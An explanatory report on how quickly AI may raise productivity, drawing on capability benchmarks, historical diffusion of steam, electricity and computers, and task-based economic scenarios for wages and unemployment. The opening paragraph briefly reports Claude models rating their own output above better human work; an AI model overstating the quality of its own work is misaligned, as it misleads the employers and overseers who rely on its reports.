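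Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. That last failing matters a good deal economically, because an employer who can't trust AI to find the faulty 18% of a report has to pay someone to look for it. These results come from one organisation's work, graded by the people who know it best, and other employers may have lower standards.

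METR's tests leave out much of what makes real jobs difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of the differences: a program can score every task, no task involves working with anyone else, and few involve scarce resources or penalties for mistakes. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful.

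Models also struggle to find the right information. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes GDPx, a November 2026 test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which models handle long assignments in simulated workplaces. One assignment requires them to search about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that on a similar test in June, Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. All-or-nothing grading makes such results look worse than they are, since a report that meets nineteen of twenty requirements fails.

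AI also struggles to tell when a project is going badly. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which two agents each had six days to answer the question behind an unpublished research paper. They read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but kept pursuing approaches that led nowhere. The original papers' authors rejected both results. The experiment covered only two papers, so the evidence is very limited.

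Low scores today don't have to mean a long wait. If GDPx scores rose as fast as those on the Remote Labor Index have, they would go from 12% to 90% in about 16 months. But Naam argues that usable work isn't improving as fast as test scores, based on figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. After Naam's adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

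The table applies the doubling formula to three starting points, each with a target of 2,000 hours.

| Starting point | Task length | Doublings needed | Date if each takes 4 months | Date if each takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests, 50% success, May 2026 | 16 hours | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| METR's tests, 80% success, May 2026 | 4 hours | 9.0 | May 2029 | August 2031 |
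| OpenAI's internal work, 80% success, October 2026 | 16 minutes | 12.9 | Early 2031 | April 2034 |

Naam estimates that test-based figures overstate the length of task AI can handle at OpenAI by a factor of 33. A constant factor would delay the date by only five doublings, or 20 months at the faster pace. But Naam also finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the tests. If that continues, the doubling time is longer than seven months and even April 2034 is too early. Five months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether it will. Some of the gap also exists because METR's times come from programmers who are new to the task, while a company's own experts work faster.

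### From usable work to productivity

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) measured how much faster people work as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or analysing a statistical test. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 AI models or none. Tasks took 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus another $15 if expert graders gave the work at least 5 out of 7.

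People with any AI model earned 81% more per minute, before bonuses, than people without one. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. The reduction was 10.7% for analysis and writing and 4.8% for tasks that involved several steps with outside tools, though the second figure was too small to distinguish from chance.

These gains are much smaller than the growth in time horizons. By Lee's figures, the horizon grew 360-fold in less than three years, from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to GPT-5. Over the same period, a decline of 8% a year would have cut the time per task by about a fifth. Merali's participants had only a text chat with few tools, so the experiment probably understates what current agents can do.

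Another possible reason is that people made the work worse when they used the strongest models. The best models were graded above 6 out of 7 when they worked alone, but people averaged about 4.3 on the same kinds of task whichever model they used. A firm that let AI do such tasks alone might therefore gain much more than the experiment implies, if it could identify them.

From these results Merali projects that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% in a decade, or 1.8% a year. The calculation adapts a formula by the economist Daron Acemoglu:

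0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

The first number is the share of tasks that AI can affect and the last is labour's share of their cost. The middle one is the average gain in productivity on those tasks. Merali starts from the 81% gain, assumes that task times fall 8% a year, and takes the result after five years, 175%, as the average for the decade. The projection assumes that:

- AI affects 19.9% of tasks throughout the decade, and it pays to use AI for all of them. Acemoglu's formula has a separate factor for profitability, which Merali in effect sets to one.
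- Gains on short tasks by consultants, analysts and managers carry over to longer projects and to every other affected occupation.
- Task times keep falling 8% a year. In the period Merali studied, the computing power used to train models grew about sixfold a year, and ten more years of that would mean a 70-million-fold increase.
- The mix of tasks in the economy stays the same, and AI doesn't speed up research. Merali notes that faster research could make the true gain larger.

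The 175% is questionable because Acemoglu's formula uses the saving in labour cost, and a worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time per task. With 64% in the formula, the gain over the decade is about 7%. The larger gain that 175% produces would require people to shift much of their spending towards whatever AI makes cheaper.

### What the trends can date

Trends in AI capability can support a forecast of when AI will reach a given capability, as long as the forecaster names the test and the success rate and allows for an error of several years. For example, we can reasonably expect AI to start completing year-long software tasks about half the time, under test conditions, between 2028 and the early 2030s. Even this range assumes that the doubling time holds, but it could shorten if AI speeds up AI research, or lengthen if companies can no longer afford to keep increasing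 the computing power they use.

Forecasting when AI will change the economy requires information that capability trends don't contain, such as how long firms take to adopt AI, who is liable for its mistakes, and whether customers will want more of a product when AI makes it cheaper.

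## How long did earlier technologies take, and is AI spreading faster?

People who expect AI to take decades to transform the economy usually argue from history. Steam, electricity and the computer all existed for a long time before they raised productivity much, mostly because firms were slow to put them to use.

### Steam, electricity and the computer

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. According to *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003), steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, and even in 1870 mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power. Crafts estimates that Watt's engine took about 80 years to have its major effect on productivity. The published version (Crafts, 2004) puts the peak effect about a hundred years after the invention.

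Electricity spread faster. According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), American factories probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but steam engines still provided about 80% of the power for machinery around 1900. Electricity's share passed half by 1919 and reached nearly 80% in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). From 1919 to 1929, total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew more than 5% a year, after about thirty years of growth below 1%.

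The economic historian Paul David (1990) used this record to explain a puzzle about computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", as Bove (2026) recalls in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient*. David replied that people in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. Only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. David adds that 1900 was about as long after Edison's first lamps and power stations as 1990 was after the first microprocessor, which he dates to 1970, in a passage quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023).

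Five years later, David looked right. The economist Chad Syverson writes in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), a paper for the US think tank Economic Innovation Group, that US labour productivity grew nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004.

| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Steam matches water power, 1830 | 61 | 22,300 |
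| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | Peak effect on productivity growth | About 100 | 36,500 |
| Electricity, US factories | First electric drive, 1883 | Half of factory power, 1919 | 36 | 13,100 |
| Electricity, US | First power stations, about 1881 | Major boost to growth, about 1920 | About 40 | 14,600 |
| Computers, US | Microprocessor, 1970 | Productivity growth rises, 1995 | 25 | 9,100 |

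All of these lags are longer than 7,000 days, but their length depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen. Crafts calculates that information technology was already adding 0.68 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. Differences in how statisticians adjust computer prices for quality may account for up to 0.2 points of that. Computers therefore had a sizeable effect long before 1995, and economists missed it partly because they had expected much more.

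The starting date matters just as much for AI. Suppose AI takes 25 years to raise productivity, as the microprocessor did. Counting from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet transformed image recognition, the rise would come in 2037, about 4,000 days from now. Counting from 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, it would come in 2042, after about 5,700 days. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it would come in late 2047, after about 7,700 days. Each starting date is reasonable, so we can't use the computer's history to tell which half of the 1,000-to-7,000-day range is more likely, or whether the range is long enough.

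### Lags across many countries

Three famous cases are a small sample. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, or about 16,400 days. They rarely had a record of when a country first used a technology, so they inferred the date from the shape of its usage curve, since use grows fastest just after a technology arrives and then slows. This method often fails. In their 2008 draft, they discarded nearly a third of their estimates because these put adoption more than ten years before the invention.

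The lags have shortened a great deal. In the draft, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner on average, and the pattern was about the same before and after 1950. Railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 6 years for the internet and only 2 years for 4G mobile networks.

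The lags of 41 and 45 years run from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, which can happen long before most firms there use it, so it would be a mistake to add them to the date when AI becomes capable enough. By this measure, AI has already arrived in the United States, where several of the leading developers release their models. The averages also include many poor countries that waited decades for railways and telephones.

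The shortening of lags is more relevant, but it has exceptions. Solar power had an average lag of 56 years and electric cars 37, though both inventions date from after 1950. The 4G figure counts people who live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The trend also varies greatly with the period chosen. Extending Fink and colleagues' trend for all technologies to one invented in 2022 gives a lag of about 8 years, or 3,000 days, while extending their trend since 1990 gives about a year and a half. The later trend is based only on three generations of mobile phone network, each of which replaced or improved something people already had.

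### Why firms took so long

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned long metal shafts under the ceilings. Belts connected each machine to a shaft. According to Devine, machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, the shafts turned all day even when few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop an entire room or factory.

The first owners to buy large electric motors mostly used them to turn the same shafts. Later they divided the machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a shorter shaft. The last step, "unit drive", gave each machine its own motor. This step brought the largest gains and required a different factory. Owners could now arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and could build lighter, single-storey plants because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. They could also change one department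 without shutting down the others.

David and Wright think the main obstacle was that the old factories still worked. An owner with a serviceable steam plant could lose money by replacing it, even if a new electric plant would have been better. Electric factories also needed supporting equipment, above all large power stations and regional networks, and electricity did not become much cheaper until after 1914. David points out that the principles of the new factories were clear early on, but architects and engineers had to work out the details for many industries and places before enough of them had experience.

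Steam engines were also inefficient for a long time. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds of coal for work that the best engines of the early twentieth century did with 2, according to Crafts, and many users found water power cheaper. Some of steam's hundred-year lag was therefore time spent improving the engines. Adding the whole lag to a date when AI is already good and cheap would count that time twice.

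Electricity was only one cause of the boom of the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% relative to prices within a decade. This gave employers more reason to save labour, and the good investment climate helped them pay for new plants. David and Wright attribute the boom to this combination. If the boom had come ten years earlier or later, the lag usually cited for electricity might be 30 or 50 years instead of 40.

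Many firms are using AI the way factory owners first used electric motors, adding it without reorganizing the work around it. An employee may draft a report with AI in an hour, but the report still waits two weeks for the same four people to approve it. To get the larger gain, the firm has to decide which approvals it still needs, who answers for mistakes and what the four people should do instead. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, found companies in information, healthcare, finance and electricity supply experimenting with AI to cut costs, though regulation, a shortage of skills and high adoption costs often held them back.

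### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call this the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity first falls below the true figure and later grows faster than true productivity. For example, a firm with 100 workers might have ten of them stop making products for a year to redesign its work around AI.

| | Before | Redesign year | Afterwards |
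|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making products | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Products made | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.5 million |
| Value of the redesign work | None | $1.0 million | None |
| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $105,000 |
| Output per worker, counting the redesign | $100,000 | $100,000 | $105,000 |

If the ten workers had built a new office, statisticians would have counted it as output. A better way of organising work is also an asset that will help the firm produce more later, but national accounts mostly leave it out while still counting the ten workers' hours. Measured productivity therefore falls 10% in the redesign year, though the firm produces as much value as before. The next year it rises by almost 17%, though the true rise is 5%.

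Measured total factor productivity has a second error. The firm now has a $1 million asset, which has a yearly cost in interest and wear. If that cost is 15% of the asset's value, $150,000 of the extra $500,000 in output is the normal return on an investment. Statisticians can't see the asset, so they credit the whole $500,000 to higher efficiency and report a gain of 5% instead of 3.5%.

In a whole economy, firms invest at different times and may keep investing more each year, so the early phase can last a long time. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) estimated the investment missing from official figures that went with research, software and computer hardware. Their adjusted figure for US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. This widening gap implies that official figures understated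 productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over that period, more than three decades after the microprocessor.

AI could therefore change how firms work years before the change appears in official productivity figures. Syverson says these figures can understate productivity for well over a decade, or more than 3,650 days. But the J-curve gives optimists only weak support, because productivity growth would also be weak if AI had little effect. To tell a delayed effect from a small one, researchers would have to measure what firms spend on training and reorganisation, then check whether the firms that spent the most did better later.

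### How far AI has spread

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. People can use chatbots on computers and phones they already own, without rewiring a building. Early use also grew quickly. Nearly 40% of American workers used generative AI in 2024, within about two years of ChatGPT's release, according to a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming that Baily and colleagues cite. Electric light had reached 3% of homes almost two decades after the first power stations.

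The comparison makes AI's spread look faster than it is, though, because a worker who tried a chatbot once counts as a user. Gallup found that half of US workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily. The Pew Research Center found that 21% used AI for at least some of their work in September 2025.

Surveys of firms disagree even more. The Census Bureau found that about 17% of US firms used AI in March 2026, while the consulting firm McKinsey had reported 88% in November 2025. Most of the gap probably arises because the Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, in which most firms are small, while McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large corporations. Large firms do seem to use AI much more. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), cites Census figures showing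 that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and that those firms employed 32% of workers.

None of these figures measures the share of work that people do with AI. A law firm counts as a user even if it summarises one contract a week with AI and reviews two hundred without it. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume a much lower figure, with AI playing a part in only 1.4% of all work. They estimate, based on which tasks people use Claude for, that AI now affects about 14% of work, and they assume that people or firms use AI in 10% of the cases where such a task comes up.

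That estimate may be too low. The 14% dates from late 2025, leaves out tasks for which people rarely used Claude, and gives half weight to tasks that AI only assists with. The 10% is a judgement, since no survey measures it directly. Even if the true figure were three times as high, it would be about 4%, far below the 32% of workers whose employers use AI. A forecaster who treats adoption by employers as a measure of AI's share of work would therefore greatly overstate how far AI has spread.

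### How long the rest might take

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, as forecasters do with test scores. If s is the share of affected work done with AI, t is time in years, and t0 is the moment when the share reaches one half, then

s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

where k sets the speed. Rearranging gives

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = k(t − t0)

At 10% adoption the left side is ln(1/9), or −ln 9. At 90% it is ln 9. Between the two it rises by 2 × ln 9, which equals ln 81, or about 4.39. The time from 10% to 90% is therefore

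T = ln(81) ÷ k

Korinek and colleagues provide the numbers needed to find k. They start from 10% in mid-2026 and assume that the share reaches 20%, 40% or 60% at the start of 2030, three and a half years later. That gives

k = ln(9 × s2030 ÷ (1 − s2030)) ÷ 3.5

where s2030 is the share in 2030. With 40%, for example, k is ln(6) ÷ 3.5, or 0.51, and T is 8.6 years.

| Share in 2030 | k per year | From 10% to 90% | Half of affected work | 90% of affected work |
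|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | About 6,900 days | End of 2035 | Mid-2045 |
| 40% | 0.51 | About 3,100 days | Autumn 2030 | Early 2035 |
| 60% | 0.74 | About 2,200 days | Mid-2029 | Mid-2032 |

These durations are calculated from assumptions and are not findings about AI. Korinek and colleagues chose the 2030 shares to illustrate modest, substantial and extreme change, and did not assign them probabilities.

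The estimated time depends almost as much on the starting share as on the share for 2030. If people actually did 5% of affected work with AI in mid-2026, reaching 40% by 2030 requires a steeper curve, and the time from 10% to 90% falls from 3,100 days to about 2,200. If customers or the law require a human to do a fifth of affected work, the share can't rise above 80%, so it never reaches 90%.

Real technologies may not follow the logistic curve either. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the pattern breaks down once researchers measure how intensively people use a technology as well as how many have adopted it. The share of work done with AI depends on both. The share of work that AI could affect will also grow as AI improves. Korinek and colleagues assume that it rises from 14% of all work to 20%, 30% or 50% by 2030. Even in their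 extreme case, AI is involved in only 30% of all work by then.

Electric motors provided less than 5% of factory power in 1899 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve through those two points takes about 31 years, or roughly 11,000 days, to go from 10% to 90%. In all three AI scenarios, AI spreads much faster than electricity did, and in the fastest it spreads about five times as fast. The early growth in users makes that plausible, but the share of work done with AI is still too small and too poorly measured to confirm it.

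### Which past cases resemble AI

Forecasters who compare AI with steam and electricity will predict a longer lag than those who choose faster cases, such as the internet, 4G and, most dramatically, American war production. US factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, a sixteenfold increase in under 1,500 days. In early 1942 the government stopped civilian car production, and carmakers switched to aircraft engines, tanks and other weapons. Large firms can evidently reorganise in months if they have to.

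But the war removed most of the usual causes of delay. The government would buy almost everything the factories could make, and it paid for many of the new plants. It had also closed the owners' old lines of business, so they didn't have to decide whether to keep them. And the factories didn't have to invent a new way of working, because David and Wright date the spread of the moving assembly line and unit drive through American industry to the 1920s.

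Railways fall between the extremes. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and Crafts reports that by the early 1850s Britain had its main routes and about 7,000 miles of track. That took a little over 20 years, or about 7,500 days, even though investment was so heavy that by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30% of a year's GDP.

In these cases, a technology spread quickly when little else had to change, or when somebody with enough money and authority forced everything to change at once. AI partly fits the first description, because a worker can start using a chatbot immediately, much as a phone owner could start using 4G. This may be why the number of users has grown so fast. Redesigning a hospital or an insurance company around AI is closer to rebuilding a factory for unit drive. That could still happen faster than the factory changes of the 1920s, because procedures and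 software are cheaper to replace than buildings, and AI might help with the redesign. But no company can order its regulators, suppliers and customers to change at the same time, as the American government could in 1942.

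## What do models of tasks and jobs imply for the next decade?

The speed of adoption is one of three numbers behind most economists' estimates of what AI will do for productivity. The other two are the share of work that AI could affect and the gain on each task where people use it:

productivity gain ≈ share of work affected × share of that work done with AI × gain per task

Suppose that preparing invoices accounts for 2% of all labour costs, that firms use AI for half of their invoices, and that AI cuts the labour cost of those invoices by 40%. Labour costs then fall by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4%. Labour makes up about 60% of all costs, so most estimates multiply by labour's share to get a saving of 0.24% of all costs. Economists add up such savings over every task. Under Hulten's theorem, the total roughly equals the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), as long as the changes are small.

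### Why the estimates differ

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reaches one of the lowest estimates. For the United States over ten years, the calculation is roughly

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

One estimate of AI's effect on productivity multiplies four numbers: the share of work AI can affect (about 20%), the share of that work where using AI is profitable (23%), the saving in labour costs where firms use it (27%), and labour's share of total costs (57%). The product is about 0.7% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The 23% is probably the weakest of the four, because it comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system before it can automate anything. A firm that wants a language model to summarise contracts has much less to build.

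Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, an estimate for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, keeps the 23% but finds that AI could affect 40% of GDP. Arnon and Acemoglu use the same ratings, which sort tasks into five groups by how much of each task AI could do. In one group, AI could do 50% to 90% of each task, but the raters also gave the group a score of 0.5 to make comparisons easier. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task, which fell just short of the cut-off, so he left the group out. Arnon includes it at 70%, the middle of its range, and this difference accounts for much of the gap between the two forecasts.

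Arnon also expects AI to improve, raising the share of GDP where using it is cost-effective from just under 10% to about 15% over two decades, and the saving in labour costs from 25% to an eventual 40%. With labour's share at 57%, the formula gives a gain of 1.3% using the initial figures and 3.4% using the later ones. After allowing for slow adoption and shifts between industries, Arnon projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. AI's projected contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, about 2,000 days from now. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, assumes 0.1 points a year over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*.

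Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expect larger gains. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over ten years. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimated that it would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, but only 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, where finance, software and professional services make up less of the economy.

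Their gain per task, 30%, is close to Acemoglu's. But they apply it to capital as well as labour, because someone who finishes a report sooner also frees up the computer and the office. That removes the 57% from the formula and raises the result by three quarters. They also expect 30% to 60% of US firms to use AI in their core business by 2034, depending on whether it spreads like electricity, like computers and the internet, or like mobile phones. If half of US work were exposed to AI, the top of that range would give a gain of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 9%, over ten years. This may be too high, because it assumes that firms using AI in their core business use it for every suitable task.

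Goldman Sachs's estimate is higher still, at 1.5 points a year, although its economists thought AI could do about a quarter of US tasks, not much more than Acemoglu's fifth. Growth of 1.5 points a year for ten years adds up to 16%. To produce that much extra without more capital, AI would have to free up about 14% of all working time, and people would have to spend that time on equally productive work. Acemoglu's first three numbers imply that AI would free up only 1.2%. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from adoption and the gain per task. Goldman Sachs also starts its ten years only once adoption is widespread, so its forecast leaves out the slowest part of the process.

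| Estimate | Work affected | Share done with AI | Gain per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% off labour costs | TFP up 0.7% in ten years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, phased in | 25%, rising to 40%, off labour costs | TFP up 1.5% by 2035 |
| OECD, 2025 | 10% to 80%, depending on the industry | 30% to 60% of US firms by 2034 | 30% | US labour productivity up 4% to 14% in ten years |
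| Goldman Sachs | About 25% | Widespread from the start | Not stated as one number | US labour productivity up 16% in ten years |

The last two results look larger partly because labour productivity also rises when firms buy more equipment.

A more serious weakness of the lower estimates is that they are based only on the abilities of recent models such as GPT-4, as *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out. The ratings of which tasks AI can affect describe language models as of 2023, and many of the trials used to estimate the gains per task relied on models from about the same time. On METR's tests, the length of task that AI can complete has since grown from 4 minutes to 16 hours. Acemoglu's 0.7% may be a fair estimate of what GPT-4 would have done for the economy by the mid-2030s, but it is probably too low for the models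 already available to firms.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues let all three numbers rise over time, and they also model what happens to workers and capital. In their model, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4% of workers. Tasks in all other jobs, from construction to care work, stay the same.

AI either helps a worker with a task or does the task outright, in which case the money that paid for the labour goes to the owners of capital instead. Some automation also creates new tasks for people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which means that if AI halves the price of a task, customers buy only about 40% more of it. They therefore spend less on it in total, and it needs fewer workers.

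All three scenarios start from the mid-2026 estimates described earlier and differ in what they assume for 2030. Korinek and colleagues measure the gain per task in natural logarithms, so 0.30 means 35% more output for the same cost, 0.45 means 57% more and 0.80 means more than twice as much.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
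| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| The three multiplied | 0.004 to 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.240 |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% to 90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying the products by labour's 60% share gives TFP gains of 0.7%, 3.2% and 14.4%. The full model gives 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%, so the simple formula works well even for large changes. The model's other results for the start of 2030 are:

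| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
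| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, because their share of income falls by a quarter while GDP rises by a third. Capital owners receive the entire gain. Among workers, electricians and nurses' aides do very well and office workers do badly. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore what cognitive workers lose. They add that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

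The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios, so the substantial one isn't necessarily its best guess just because it is in the middle. It compares each scenario with published forecasts. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, the substantial one to Goldman Sachs's, and the extreme one to work that expects AGI, such as *AI 2027*. It also lists Arnon's Penn Wharton paper among the forecasts that resemble the substantial scenario, but Arnon's gain of 1.5% by 2035 is smaller than the modest scenario's gain by 2030.

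### When the scenarios separate

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027 because the three inputs multiply. In the extreme scenario, the share of work affected grows 3.6-fold between mid-2026 and 2030, the share done with AI grows sixfold, and the gain per task grows 1.8-fold, so their product grows 38-fold. The projections show AI raising TFP by only about 0.4%, 0.9% and 2.7% in the three scenarios by the start of 2028. Two years later, the extreme scenario is nearly 14 percentage points ahead of the modest one.

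Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are growing (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). That seems right for the inputs, which researchers can measure directly, but it is less likely to be true of GDP. The modest and substantial scenarios differ by only half a point of TFP at the start of 2028, and an ordinary recession or investment boom could easily hide that difference.

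The scenarios stop at the start of 2030, about 1,120 days from December 2026. Extending the same curves shows when each scenario would reach a given TFP gain. The paper does not include this extension, and the resulting dates assume that nothing else changes.

| TFP gain from AI | Extreme | Substantial | Modest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | March 2028, about 450 days | January 2030, about 1,120 days | Mid-2036, about 3,500 days |
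| 14.4% | January 2030, about 1,120 days | Early 2034, about 2,700 days | Never |

The modest scenario never reaches 14.4% because its gain per task stays at 35%, so even if people used AI for all cognitive work, TFP would rise only 11%. In that scenario, better models would have to make each task much cheaper before AI could transform the economy, however widely people used it.

### What slows the result

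Capital has the largest effect on output. GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP in every scenario because firms also invest more, mostly to automate work. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. The paper assumes that capital is normally worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so the extra capital is worth nearly two years of GDP, almost all of it added in three and a half years. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about capital is higher than past saving rates would imply, but argues that investors worldwide can finance data centres and that builders can finish them in a year or two. The extreme scenario therefore needs an investment boom much larger than the current one as well as very capable AI.

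If capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% above the path without AI instead of 32%, and the average wage is 9% below that path instead of 10% above it. Machines that do office work would be scarce and expensive, and their owners would keep more of the gain.

Workers also need time to change jobs. In normal times, only about one in seven unemployed people who find work moves between cognitive and other occupations. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that searching for a job outside one's own group is 17% as effective as searching within it. They lower this figure to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician and many others would be searching at the same time. Employers in the other occupations also take time to advertise new posts. In the extreme scenario,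 cognitive employment falls 21.5% by 2030, and the rest of the economy has not yet absorbed everyone who left.

Unemployment among cognitive workers depends mostly on how fast their wages fall. The authors assume that the cognitive wage moves halfway to its market-clearing level each year. If it moved only a tenth of the way, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would reach 24%, while those who kept their jobs would earn slightly more than without AI. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

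Dario Amodei has forecast that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% by May 2030. Only the extreme scenario of the three reaches that range, with unemployment at 11.9% four months before the deadline. With fully flexible wages, the same AI would leave overall unemployment at 3.1%. Amodei could then be right about how AI affects demand for office workers but wrong about unemployment, so a forecast about jobs should also cover pay.

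### What the public expects

The polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults about the same inputs in August 2026. Of these, 24% said AI can already build and maintain a working software product, and 52% expected it to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. While 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, 40% said it never will.

In the median answers for 2030, AI can do six of eight listed tasks, people use it for 40% of what it can do, and it cuts the time for a suitable task by about a third. Respondents expected a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for an ordinary job search. Korinek and colleagues ran their model separately for each of the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. The median result was GDP 8.6% above the path without AI and unemployment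 of 4.6%, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP results ran from 3% to 19%.

Nobody in the survey forecast GDP or unemployment, so these figures show only what people's beliefs about AI imply in this model. Those beliefs also depend on the question. Asked about their own working hours, people in cognitive jobs gave a median answer that AI would be able to do 27% of the work by 2030, but their answers about the eight tasks implied 71%. If 27% is right, AI will affect about 17% of all work in 2030, which is less than in the modest scenario. People may well underestimate how much of their own job AI could do, but they also know it better than they know contract law or bookkeeping.

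### What the model leaves out

Of the things left out of the analysis, robots are the most likely to bring the dates forward. The authors assume that AI does not affect physical work, which is largely why they stop at 2030. With capable robots, output would grow faster, and displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move to. Filippucci and colleagues also found a larger productivity gain when they combined AI with robotics. Without robotics, they warn, people may soon have enough of the services that AI makes cheaper and spend more of their money on things that AI barely improves.

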